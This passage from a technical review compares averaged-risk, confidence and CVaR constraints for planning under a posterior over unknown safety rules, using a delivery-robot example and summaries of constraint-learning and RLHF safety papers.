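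A policy whose average risk is at most 0.0005 therefore always passes the confidence constraint, and one whose average risk exceeds 0.0595 always fails it. The upper threshold is 119 times the lower. The robot's three routes have average risks of 0.013, 0.0068 and 0.002, all between the two thresholds, so average risk alone doesn't determine whether any of them passes.

Engineers encountered the second bound when assessing safety software. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software-based protection system was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in this figure. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that because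 people were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as the true value. The paper derives the bound above to find out when this step is valid. For the average failure probability to be at most 0.001, an assessor needs 99.91% confidence that the true probability is below 0.0001.

Swapping ε and β leaves the bound unchanged, so doubt about a claim affects the bound as much as the claimed failure rate does. In practice the doubt is usually much larger. Someone who is 99% sure that a failure probability is below 0.00001 can conclude only that the average is at most about 0.01, and nearly all of this comes from the remaining 1%. For the robot, a confidence constraint with ε = 0.005 and β = 0.005 would be enough to guarantee an average risk of at most 0.01.

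Knowing more about the improbable hypotheses can lower the bound. If the designers know that v(θ) never exceeds 0.40, as on all three routes, the worst average under the original thresholds falls from 0.0595 to 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.0295. A more detailed description of the posterior can also lower it. For instance, if v(θ) is at most 0.01 with probability 0.95, between 0.01 and 0.1 with probability 0.04, and higher with probability 0.01, then placing each share at the top of its interval gives a worst average of 0.0235.

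Runs without a failure help much more, because they almost never happen when the failure probability is very high. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident, before any tests, that the failure probability is below 0.0005, and who claims nothing else about it. The worst-case average failure probability is 0.0105 before testing, 0.0030 after one successful demand and 0.00057 after 50. It approaches 0.0005 but never goes below it, since the worst prior puts the whole 99% exactly at 0.0005. If the assessor also gives a probability of 0.5 to the software being perfect, the worst-case average can fall below 0.0005, reaching 0.00022 after 500 successful demands.

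Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general problem, in which the assessor states prior probabilities for any number of intervals and the software may already have failed some tests. As the intervals get narrower, the worst case converges to the ordinary Bayesian answer. They also note that the most pessimistic prior for the chance of future failures may not be the most pessimistic for a posterior bound on the failure probability. This matches the two extreme posteriors above. The average is highest when the doubtful 5% is at v = 1. The lowest average at which a policy can fail the confidence constraint occurs when slightly more than 5% lies just above ε.

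### Counting clean trial runs

The extreme posteriors have all their probability at two points. A smoother posterior arises if the designers know nothing about a new route except how its trial runs went. Let every violation probability between 0 and 1 be equally plausible beforehand, and let n independent trial runs all end without a violation. The likelihood of this record is (1 − v)^n, so the posterior density is

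p( v | D ) = (n + 1)(1 − v)^n

This is the Beta(1, n + 1) distribution, from a standard family for unknown proportions. Its mean is 1/(n + 2), and the posterior probability that v ≤ ε is 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1).

An average risk of at most 0.01 requires n + 2 ≥ 100, or 98 clean runs. Having 95% confidence that v ≤ 0.01 requires 0.99^(n+1) ≤ 0.05, or 298 clean runs. After 98 clean runs, that confidence is only 63%. The confidence constraint requires about three times as many clean runs here, although both constraints use the same rate of 0.01.

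The factor of three depends almost entirely on β. For large n the posterior is close to an exponential distribution, whose mean lies at its 63rd percentile and whose 95th percentile is three times the mean. In general, the ratio between the numbers of runs the two constraints require is close to the natural logarithm of 1/β, which is 3.0 for β = 0.05 and 4.6 for β = 0.01. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report that 4,602 demands without a failure support 99% confidence (β = 0.01) that the failure probability is below 0.001. Under the same uniform prior, an average failure probability of 0.001 would take only 998 such demands.

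Markov's inequality gives a very loose bound for a posterior of this shape. A designer who used it to ensure the confidence constraint would set α to 0.0005 and require 1,998 clean runs, although 298 are enough.

The numbers of runs the two constraints require become closer in ratio as violations increase. *Lifetime sample size* (2026) gives the posterior after m violations in N runs as Beta(m + 1, N − m + 1), which has mean (m + 1)/(N + 2). With one violation, the averaged constraint needs 198 runs in total and the confidence constraint needs 472. With ten violations, the totals are 1,098 and about 1,690, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 3.0 when there are no violations. The ratio falls because the posterior becomes more symmetrical and narrower relative to its mean.

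This is an instance of a general result about large samples. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) explain in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, under mild conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.64 standard deviations above its mean. For a policy whose v(θ) varies smoothly with the unknown parameters, the confidence constraint then amounts to an averaged constraint with a safety margin of 1.64 posterior standard deviations, and quadrupling the data halves the margin. But this result assumes that the number of observations of every state and action grows without limit, which is often not true of demonstrations.

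A small posterior probability of disaster can make the average-risk constraint the stricter one instead. All the calculations above assume that someone notices every violation, an assumption that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues state explicitly for their tests. Suppose the robot has 400 clean trials on record, but the designers still assign a posterior probability of 0.02 to the hypothesis that it commits a violation on every run and the observer cannot recognise it. They assign the remaining 0.98 to the smooth posterior. The confidence that v ≤ 0.01 is then 0.98 × 0.982 ≈ 0.96, which satisfies the confidence constraint. The average risk is 0.98/402 + 0.02 ≈ 0.022, more than twice the limit. More clean runs can't reduce the 0.02, because the record is certain to be clean if this hypothesis is true.

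Which constraint is stricter therefore depends on the shape of the posterior. For α = ε and a small β, the confidence constraint is usually stricter if the posterior tapers off smoothly, but the averaged constraint can be stricter if the posterior has a small lump of probability at a very high v(θ). Posteriors over forbidden zones can easily have such lumps, since a path that is harmless under one map may run through the zone under another.

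### The average over the worst share of the posterior

The conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance also known as expected shortfall, is here the average of v(θ) over the worst share β of the posterior. It depends on both how probable the doubtful hypotheses are and how bad they are.

To calculate it, the designers rank the hypotheses from the highest v(θ) to the lowest and go down the list until they have collected a total probability of β. They then average v(θ) over that probability, counting only as much of the last hypothesis as they need. On the shortcut, the worst 5% consists of the large zone's 0.03, with v = 0.40, and a further 0.02 from the other zones, with v = 0.001:

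(0.03 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.001) / 0.05 ≈ 0.24

On the ordinary route, the medium and large zones have a combined probability of 0.10 and the same v(θ), so the CVaR, the average over the worst 5%, is 0.05. The detour's CVaR is 0.002. If the designers limit CVaR to 0.01, only the detour is acceptable.

Counting only part of a hypothesis changes the result. Many texts define CVaR as the average of all values at or beyond the chosen percentile, which is correct for a continuous distribution. The shortcut's 95th percentile is 0.001, and no hypothesis gives the shortcut a lower violation probability, so this definition would average over the entire posterior and return 0.013, the ordinary average risk. Averaging only the values strictly above the percentile would give 0.40. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several such definitions and show that they can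 differ when a distribution has jumps. The version that counts only part of the last value matches the idea of an average loss in the worst cases, and it changes continuously with the share of cases averaged.

The same number comes out of a minimisation over a single variable t:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[ max(v(θ) − t, 0) | D ] / β }

For the shortcut, the minimum is at t = 0.001, where the expression is 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.399 / 0.05 ≈ 0.24. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses this formula for a planner that infers the demonstrator's reward function from demonstrations. The posterior is usually a finite set of sampled reward functions, so the definition for continuous distributions doesn't apply.

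If CVaR is at most ε, both constraints hold. If the policy failed the confidence constraint, P( v(θ) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ 1 − β, hypotheses with v(θ) > ε would have a total probability above β. They would fill the entire worst β share of the posterior, so the average over that share, which is the CVaR, would exceed ε. The average risk is also at most ε, because the average over the worst part of the posterior can't be lower than the average over the whole. Acerbi and Tasche prove more generally that CVaR never increases as the share grows.

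Markov's inequality fits into the same scheme. Setting t = 0 in the formula shows that CVaR is at most E[v(θ) | D]/β, which is at most ε if the average risk is at most εβ. The implications therefore form a chain:

E[ v(θ) | D ] ≤ εβ ⟹ CVaR ≤ ε ⟹ P( v(θ) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ 1 − β and E[ v(θ) | D ] ≤ ε

With the uniform prior and a reliable observer, after n clean trial runs of the robot, the posterior's CVaR is c + (1 − c)/(n + 2), where c is the posterior's 95th percentile. The CVaR drops to 0.01 after 397 runs.

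| Requirement | Clean runs needed | Average risk at that point | Confidence that v ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk at most 0.01 | 98 | 0.0100 | 0.63 |
| 95% confidence that v ≤ 0.01 | 298 | 0.0033 | 0.95 |
| CVaR at most 0.01, for β = 0.05 | 397 | 0.0025 | 0.98 |
| Average risk at most 0.0005 | 1,998 | 0.0005 | over 0.999 |

The limit on CVaR can be stricter than both constraints combined. If v(θ) is 0.40 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, the average risk is 0.008 and the confidence is 0.98, so the policy passes both under the designers' settings. Its CVaR, however, is 0.16, sixteen times the limit. When the hypothesis alone determines whether a run breaks the rule, CVaR is q/β for q ≤ β, so keeping it to 0.01 requires q ≤ 0.0005, whereas the confidence constraint permits q = 0.05.

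In optimisation, a limit on CVaR often replaces a chance constraint because it is easier to handle. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) look for convex conditions that guarantee a chance constraint by replacing the indicator of a violation, which jumps from 0 to 1, with a convex function that is never smaller. Among the functions they allow, one made of two straight segments gives the tightest condition, which is a limit on CVaR. Their random quantity is a disturbance, but the inequality holds for any distribution, so a planner can apply it to the distribution of v(θ) under the posterior.

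### What reinforcement learning papers call CVaR

Reinforcement learning papers usually apply CVaR to return, the total reward in a run, where low values are bad. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, start from a posterior over models of the environment. They compute the policy's expected return under each model, and their CVaR is the average of these expected returns over the worst share of the models. If a run earns −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the policy's expected return under θ is −v(θ), and their CVaR is the negative of the one defined above. Their planner maximises a weighted sum of this CVaR and the overall average return, with weights chosen by the user, and doesn't enforce a limit.

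Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik present this mixture as an alternative to the percentile criterion, the usual objective in the field. That criterion, which has the form of the confidence constraint, maximizes the return that the policy achieves with a stated posterior probability. They object that it ignores both the mean and the worst outcomes, which lie beyond the percentile. Whether a planner should give those outcomes extra weight is a separate question from how to measure them.

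For the worst 5%, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik write 0.95, as do Brown and colleagues, while Acerbi and Tasche write 0.05. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) define a "Bayesian epistemic CVaR" as the average of the expected return over models in which it is at or below a percentile. This agrees with the definition used here when the distribution is continuous. However, their verbal summary refers to the models that are least likely according to the agent's belief. CVaR selects models by how badly the policy does in them, and an improbable model may well be harmless. The integral next to their definition also runs over the models above the percentile instead of those below.

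Methods also differ in how they treat risk over time. The probability v(θ) refers to a whole run in which the zone stays the same, and Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik also keep the model fixed throughout. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) instead applies CVaR at every step, each time to the updated posterior over the parameters, so that a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal as new observations come in. In the paper's three-step illustration, the repeated version gives a cost at least as high as a single CVaR over the whole sequence, because each step adds its own allowance for unfavorable parameters.

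Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use the same name for a different quantity, the CVaR of the return itself, without first averaging over the randomness within each model. In their example, an automated taxi can take a direct route through the city centre that is fastest on average but occasionally extremely slow, when traffic is unexpectedly heavy and the taxi is also unlucky with the lights. At the start of the day, the uncertainty about traffic conditions is epistemic and the uncertainty about the lights is aleatory, and Rigter and colleagues want a policy that is cautious about both.

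When a run either breaks or keeps a safety constraint, the average of the worst share β of outcomes contains no more information than the average risk. A run's outcome is 1 if it breaks the constraint, which happens with probability equal to the average risk, and 0 otherwise. If the average risk is at most β, the worst share β includes all the violations, so its average is the average risk divided by β.

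| Route | Average risk | CVaR of v(θ) | CVaR of the run's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.013 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary route | 0.0068 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Long detour | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The last column is 20 times the first. A planner that limited the CVaR of the outcome to ε would in effect impose the averaged constraint with α = εβ. For the robot, that α is 0.0005, and the planner would reject even the detour.

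## Which constraint do methods that learn from demonstrations and feedback impose?

Most methods that learn a constraint from demonstrations give the planner a single learned constraint, which it treats as the true one. The planner usually solves the problem described in Liu and colleagues' survey, which is to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost of a run within a limit. If the limit is the lowest possible cost, usually zero, the constraint is *hard* and every run must satisfy it. A higher limit makes it *soft*, so some runs may exceed the limit as long as the average does not. In both versions, the expectation accounts for chance in the environment and in the agent's actions, but not for doubt about whether the learned constraint is right.

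Methods that do infer a posterior have often reduced it to one constraint before planning. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier Bayesian methods, including that of Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, used the posterior to compute a mean constraint. Let φ(τ) be the probability that a trajectory τ counts as safe under a given hypothesis, and let φ̄(τ) be the posterior average of φ(τ). A planner that limits the expected value of 1 − φ̄(τ) over its own trajectories imposes the averaged constraint, because the order of the two averages makes no difference:

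E_τ[ 1 − φ̄(τ) ] = E[ E_τ[ 1 − φ(τ) ] | D ] = E[ v(θ) | D ]

This holds only if the method averages over whole trajectories. Many methods instead give each step its own safety factor and multiply the factors. Suppose that on a windless day the delivery robot's path takes ten steps across the eastern strip, which is open with posterior probability 0.90. All ten steps depend on the same unknown, so the whole path is also allowed with probability 0.90. But multiplying ten mean factors of 0.90 gives 0.35, so a planner using them would calculate an average risk of 0.65 instead of 0.10.

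### One posterior probability for the whole plan

Chou and colleagues' 2020 method keeps the full posterior for planning. It starts from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every locally optimal solution of a constrained problem must satisfy under mild regularity assumptions. Wherever the demonstrator could have improved the objective by moving in some direction, the conditions require an active constraint that blocks that direction. A solver can therefore check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a demonstration.

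Each hypothesis represents the forbidden region as a union of boxes, and θ lists the positions of the boxes' edges. The algorithm searches the space of all θ for the largest block in which every hypothesis is consistent with the demonstrations. It stores this block, removes it from the search and repeats until no consistent hypothesis is left. Chou and colleagues prove that for unions of boxes the search ends after finitely many rounds and that the stored blocks then cover every consistent hypothesis. The posterior is the prior restricted to the consistent hypotheses and rescaled.

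The planner then looks for the cheapest trajectory ξ that satisfies

P( ξ is safe | D ) ≥ 1 − ε

The left-hand side is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which ξ breaks no rule. With a uniform prior, this is a ratio of volumes. The planner chooses the trajectory together with a few blocks of hypotheses. The trajectory must be safe under every hypothesis in the blocks, and the blocks must fill a share 1 − ε of the consistent set. The trajectory may also be safe under hypotheses outside the blocks, so the calculation can understate its safety but never overstates it.

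The system's motion is deterministic, so the two constraints are the same here, and the ε in this formula is both α and β.

The main test used a simulated quadrotor that carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain width. From one demonstration, the method had to infer six parameters for the obstacle and one for the limit on control effort. No plan could satisfy every constraint consistent with the demonstration within the 30 time steps allowed, so the planner minimized ε instead of taking it as given. Its first plan climbed over all the possible obstacles but risked exceeding the control limit. This plan was safe under 69.1% of the hypotheses. If a sensor detected a violation, the quadrotor updated the posterior and switched to a backup plan.

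Chou and colleagues drew true constraints at random from the consistent set and counted violations on the way to the goal. Their policy averaged 0.54 violations. A scenario planner, which samples hypotheses and satisfies all of them until that becomes impossible, averaged 1.30. An optimistic planner, which avoids only states that are certainly forbidden, averaged 9.10.

The first plan has a 0.309 chance of a violation, but the expected number of violations for the whole task is higher because the backup plans can fail too. The backup plans' posterior probabilities of safety were 0.549, 0.563, 0.739 and 0.980. Combined with the first plan's 0.691, these give an expected total of about 0.52 violations per task, close to the 0.54 observed. A histogram of 500,000 trials also matched the predicted frequencies. The match confirms the planner's arithmetic but can't confirm the posterior, because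 the true constraints came from the same distribution that the planner used.

In another test, the true constraint was not among the hypotheses. A seven-joint robot arm had to move from below a shelf to above it, and the model described the unknown obstacle as one box. The arm swung around the shelf and hit a second box that the model did not contain. No single box could explain both this contact and the demonstrations, so the method added a second box to the model, recomputed the posterior and reached the goal. The joints moved 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 for a version without the demonstrations or the box model and 143.31 for an optimistic planner. But the method detected the model's error only through the collision. Until then, every two-box hypothesis had zero probability, so neither chance constraint could have taken the second box into account.

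A third test shows how much requiring safety under every hypothesis raises the control cost. In a maze with five obstacles of uncertain size, a planner with this requirement reached the goal at a control cost of 6.29. Chou and colleagues' planner, which weighed cost against the probability of safety, averaged 1.28. It could try uncertain passages because the quadrotor carried a laser scanner and always kept enough room to brake, so it could turn back without crashing if a passage proved unsafe.

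### Which probability does the Gaussian-process planner bound?

Boxes describe trees and hillsides poorly. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) replace them with an unknown function g that is positive at every forbidden state. Their posterior over g is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

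The data again come from the KKT conditions. For every time step of a demonstration, the method solves a small optimisation problem to check whether the known constraints alone could explain the path. If they can't, the path must touch the edge of the forbidden region, where g = 0. The conditions also give the gradient of g there, up to a scale factor. The method keeps the edge points where the gradient's direction is unique and fits the Gaussian process to them.

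The planner grows a tree of trajectories from the starting point. For each candidate extension, it computes the joint posterior probability that g ≤ 0 at every state from the root to the new state, and it adds the extension only if this probability is at least 1 − δ. The planner therefore bounds the probability that the whole trajectory is safe, which matches the definition of a violation as at least one breach in a run.

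A separate bound at each point would give a much weaker guarantee. If 20 states are each safe with probability 0.95, the whole trajectory is safe with probability 0.95 when the states are perfectly correlated, but only 0.36 when they are independent. The Gaussian process gives the correlations needed to compute the actual probability. The motion is deterministic here too, so δ is again both α and β.

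Chou, Wang and Berenson planned with δ = 0.1. They show five plans for a car on hilly ground and six for a quadrotor flying around a tree-shaped obstacle, and all eleven satisfied the true constraint. This is weak evidence for the guarantee, since eleven independent plans with a 10% risk each would all be safe 31% of the time.

They also measured how well the learned function classified individual states. For the car, classifying by the posterior mean wrongly marked 1.7% of states as safe and 0.4% as unsafe. Adding a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or about 99% confidence at each state, cut the rate of states wrongly marked safe to 0.04% but raised the rate wrongly marked unsafe to 66%. Most of the newly excluded states were far from any demonstration. The planner doesn't use this classification, but its plans also stay near the data, which the paper lists as a limitation.

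### Four ways to satisfy a posterior over formulas

Some rules concern the order of events, such as putting down the dinner plate before the bowl that goes on top of it. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, write candidate rules as formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each hypothesis is a formula, and a violation is a run that does not satisfy it. The paper proposes four criteria for satisfying a posterior over formulas:

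- *Most likely* gives a reward of 1 if the run satisfies the most probable formula and −1 if it does not.
- *Maximum coverage* adds up such rewards over all the formulas, without regard to their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret* adds them up with each formula weighted by its posterior probability.
- *Chance constrained* keeps the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drops the rest, and applies the weighted sum to those it has kept.

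All four are rewards to maximise, so none of them enforces a limit. Minimum regret comes closest to the averaged constraint. Its expected value is 1 − 2 E[ v(θ) | D ], so the policy that maximises it has the lowest average risk and meets a given α whenever any policy can.

Under the chance-constrained criterion, if the agent is certain to satisfy every formula it has kept, then v(θ) = 0 with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, so the confidence constraint holds with β = δ for any ε. If the agent can't satisfy them all, the criterion lets it trade one formula off against another, and the confidence may fall below 1 − δ.

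The chance-constrained criterion also determines which formulas to ignore before planning. In one of the paper's examples, three formulas with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 each require the agent to visit a different corner. With δ = 0.4, visiting any two of these corners would satisfy the confidence constraint. But the criterion always drops the formula with probability 0.25, even if one of the other corners is much harder to reach.

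The maximum coverage and most likely criteria correspond to neither constraint. Maximum coverage treats the formulas as equally probable, which can lead to a high average risk when they conflict. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can satisfy either two compatible formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 or a third with probability 0.80. Under maximum coverage, the agent satisfies the first two and has an average risk of at least 0.80, while under minimum regret it satisfies the third and can reduce the risk to 0.20.

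Shah and colleagues compared three of the criteria on a robot that sets a dinner table with eight objects, three of which it must stack in the right order. After thirty demonstrations, the posterior contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. In simulation, each attempt to place an object had an 80% chance of success.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders tried |
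|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and the agent that relied on it broke that rule in about half of its runs. With δ = 0.3, the agent kept only three formulas and so had dropped the true one, but it almost never violated the true formula. At least one of the three must have contained the missing rule. The overlap between the formulas protected the agent, and the posterior probability of each separate formula does not measure that overlap.

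The difference between 3 and 5 violations is too small to rank the first two rows. The rows differ more clearly in how many different orders the agent used to set the table. Of the 6,720 valid orders, the agent that tried to satisfy all 25 formulas used fewer because it also obeyed rules that the task did not have. Shah and colleagues call minimum regret the natural choice when the formulas come from demonstrations. They suggest the chance-constrained form mainly to save computation when a few formulas have most of the probability.

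### A constraint at least as strict as the true one

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues object to mean constraints because such constraints carry no confidence level and do not properly reflect the number of demonstrations. Their method lets the user choose a confidence level λ, such as 90%, and aims to output a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. More demonstrations should allow a looser constraint at the same λ.

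In the paper's driving example, φ(τ) is the share of people who would judge a trajectory τ to be safe. A neural network compares τ with every demonstration and produces fractional counts for and against its safety. These counts determine a Beta distribution for φ(τ). The algorithm then replaces φ(τ) with a low quantile φ\*(τ), chosen so that

P( φ(τ) ≥ φ\*(τ) ) = λ

Training alternates between two steps. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with high reward whose expected cost, E_τ[ 1 − φ\*(τ) ], is at most ε. The network's weights then change so as to make the demonstrations more probable. (The algorithm as printed puts the upper limit on φ\* itself. But φ\* measures safety and the paper elsewhere defines cost as 1 − φ, so the limit has to apply to 1 − φ\*.)

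A policy that meets this tightened constraint would also meet a confidence constraint if the quantiles held for all trajectories at once. Suppose that, with posterior probability at least λ, φ(τ) ≥ φ\*(τ) for every τ. Whenever this is true,

v(θ) = E_τ[ 1 − φ(τ) ] ≤ E_τ[ 1 − φ\*(τ) ] ≤ ε

and therefore P( v(θ) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ λ. This is the confidence constraint with β = 1 − λ.

Such a tightened constraint helps a planner that often changes its policy. All the policies it permits are acceptable under the same hypotheses, so a single β covers them all, which was not true for the robot that alternated between a western and a southern route.

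However, the tightened constraint rules out some policies that would satisfy the confidence constraint on their own. In that example, each extension of the zone has a probability of 0.04, and β is 0.05, so the tightened constraint can leave out only one of the two extensions. If it leaves out the southern one, it forbids the western route, even though that route satisfies the confidence constraint with a posterior probability of 0.96.

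### Confidence for each trajectory or for all of them

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues' method, however, computes the quantile separately for each trajectory, which does not give the joint statement that the derivation needs. For a simple example, replace the Beta distributions with two-valued ones. Suppose a robot can take any of ten paths, exactly one path is forbidden, and each path has a posterior probability of 0.10 of being the forbidden one. At λ = 0.9, every path passes as safe when considered alone, so φ\* is 1 for all ten. A robot that picks a path at random therefore has an expected cost of 0 under the tightened constraint. But it takes the forbidden path in one run out of ten, whichever path that is, so v(θ) is certain to be 0.10, and the posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ 0.01 is 0 instead of 0.9.

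The separate quantiles do limit the average risk. For each trajectory, 1 − φ(τ) is at most 1 − φ\*(τ) with probability λ, and it can never be more than 1. Averaging over the posterior and over the policy's trajectories gives

E[ v(θ) | D ] ≤ λε + (1 − λ)

A true confidence constraint implies this same upper bound on the average risk, and the robot with ten paths reaches it exactly. So a method designed for confidence generally imposes an averaged constraint with a rather high α. At λ = 0.7 and a very small ε, α is about 0.30.

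The two kinds of quantile agree when the hypotheses can all be ranked from loosest to strictest. For example, if the only unknown is the minimum safe distance between cars, one high percentile of that distance works for every trajectory. The delivery robot's small, medium and large zones are also nested, so a planner could forbid the medium zone and be 97% confident that this was enough.

All of this assumes that the Beta distributions are a good posterior. A network trained to make the demonstrations probable produces them, without updating a prior by Bayes' rule, so the λ a user selects is only a nominal confidence until someone checks it.

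Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested their confidence-aware method on five simulated robots with random disturbances and two highway driving tasks, one with a minimum distance between cars and one with a speed limit. They repeated each experiment 50 times. With λ = 0.7, the share of trajectories with a violation fell below 30% for every simulated robot except the pendulum, on which all the methods did poorly. In the test runs, the confidence-aware method had fewer violations than a variational Bayesian method from 2023 that plans with the mean constraint, and the difference was statistically significant in six of the seven tasks.

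For a two-legged walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 lowered both the violation rate and the reward. With λ set to 0.8, the violation rate ended below 20% for 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations. Using up to 20,000 demonstrations brought only a small further improvement. A user can therefore keep λ fixed and collect demonstrations until the reward is high enough, which the paper offers as a test of whether there is enough data.

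A violation rate and a confidence level are different quantities, but the paper treats a violation rate below 30% as consistent with 70% confidence. If a learned constraint is strict enough with probability 0.7, then in the remaining cases the policy could violate the true constraint in every run or in none. A low violation rate is closer to a check on the average risk, for which the bound above is about 0.30. Testing the confidence would require repeating the learning with fresh sets of demonstrations and counting how often the learned constraint was at least as strict as the true one. The paper lists as a limitation that there is still no way to guarantee that the policy will not violate the true constraint.

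### Cost models learned from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model on people's judgements of its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a reward model on labels of helpfulness and a separate cost model on labels of harmfulness. A response counts as harmful if its predicted cost is above zero. The method then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible under a probabilistic constraint on cost. The experiments used language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

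This method trains one cost model, so it has no posterior over cost models from which to compute the confidence. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling, since developers see only some of the prompts and responses, and the estimated cost could be too low by chance. The confidence is therefore best understood as a probability over random draws of data, as in the frequentist version of a tolerance region, with the learned cost model taken as given.

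Suppose a cost model flags none of 299 randomly chosen responses. We can then be 95% confident that it would flag at most 1% of responses to similar prompts. But a type of harm that the cost model fails to detect could occur in far more than 1% of responses, and a larger sample would only make the bound on flagged responses more precise. The paper's plots of helpfulness against harmfulness also measure both with the trained reward and cost models. They can show whether the responses satisfy the constraint as the cost model defines it, but not whether people would agree with the cost model.

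### Averages and single estimates in 2026

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses an average during learning. The method estimates Q-values, which measure the total future reward expected after taking an action in a given state. It raises the Q-values of the actions that the expert demonstrated and keeps those of actions in other states lower on average over the policy, the randomness of the environment and the uncertainty about which states are safe. This part of the objective combines aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in a single average, as the average risk does, but it does not limit the probability of a violation.

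Zhang and colleagues' method for learning without unsafe data gives neither guarantee. It trains one neural network to represent the constraint and has no posterior. Zhang and colleagues prove that a trajectory worth more than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere, provided the expert is globally optimal and the models of motion and future reward are exact. With learned models, at least 92% of the trajectories selected this way contained a real violation in each of five simulated robot tasks. That percentage measures the quality of the training examples and doesn't bound the risk of the final policy.

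The learned constraint performed well as a point estimate. On those five tasks, policies based on it averaged 35% to 97% fewer violations than policies based on ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from potentially unsafe data. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the average fell from 87.5 to 2.8 violating time steps in 1,000.

In simpler tests, the form of the constraint was known and only one number had to be estimated. For another four-legged robot, the true rule was to stay at positions of −3.0 or higher. Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit at −2.05, which is stricter than necessary, while a version of ICSDICE estimated it at −3.99, which permits some forbidden positions. Both methods returned a single number, whereas a posterior would also have given the probability that the true limit was higher than the estimate.

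## How is each constraint checked and optimised?

Checking a policy is easier than finding a good one. To check a policy, the designers need to draw hypotheses from the posterior and simulate runs of it under each hypothesis.

### Checking a fixed policy by simulation

The averaged constraint takes a single loop:

1. Draw a hypothesis θ from the posterior.
2. Simulate one run under θ and record whether it breaks the constraint.
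3. Repeat n times, with a new hypothesis each time, and divide the number of violations by n.

By the law of total probability, each repetition ends in a violation with probability equal to the average risk, so the estimate is correct on average for any n.

The confidence constraint takes two loops, one inside the other:

1. Draw K hypotheses from the posterior.
2. Simulate M runs under each and take the share of runs with a violation as the estimate of v(θ).
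3. Find the share of the K hypotheses whose estimate is at most ε.

The inner loop is necessary because a single run reveals very little about whether v(θ) is above or below 0.01.

A policy that breaks the constraint can pass a simulation check by chance, so the designers also choose a simulation error, the largest acceptable probability of this. Suppose they set it at 0.002 and keep α = ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05. The simplest check of the averaged constraint approves a policy if no simulated run contains a violation. If the average risk is above 0.01, the probability that n runs contain no violation is below 0.99^n, which first drops below 0.002 at n = 619.

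For the confidence constraint, a simple nested test splits the allowed error probability into two halves of 0.001. If the hypotheses with v(θ) > 0.01 have a total posterior probability above 0.05, K draws miss them all with probability below 0.95^K, which is under 0.001 for K = 135. The second half covers the case in which the draws include such a hypothesis but all its simulated runs are clean by chance. Dividing 0.001 among 135 hypotheses leaves 0.0000074 for each, which requires 1,176 clean runs per hypothesis. The total is 158,760 runs, about 256 times as many as for the averaged constraint.

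The simulation error is a third probability, separate from ε and β. It comes from the random numbers used in the simulation, with the posterior and the policy held fixed. More computing time reduces it but does not change v(θ) or the posterior. It also differs from the share of approved policies that are unsafe, which depends on how many unsafe policies the designers submit.

Both simple tests reject many policies that satisfy the constraints. The robot's long detour has a violation probability of 0.002 under every hypothesis, well within both limits, but the chance of completing 619 runs on it without a violation is only 29%. A practical test has to allow some violations, which requires more runs.

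| Test | Hypotheses | Runs for each | Total runs | Chance that the detour passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, no violations | 619 | 1 | 619 | 0.29 |
| Averaged, at most 5 violations | 1,550 | 1 | 1,550 | 0.91 |
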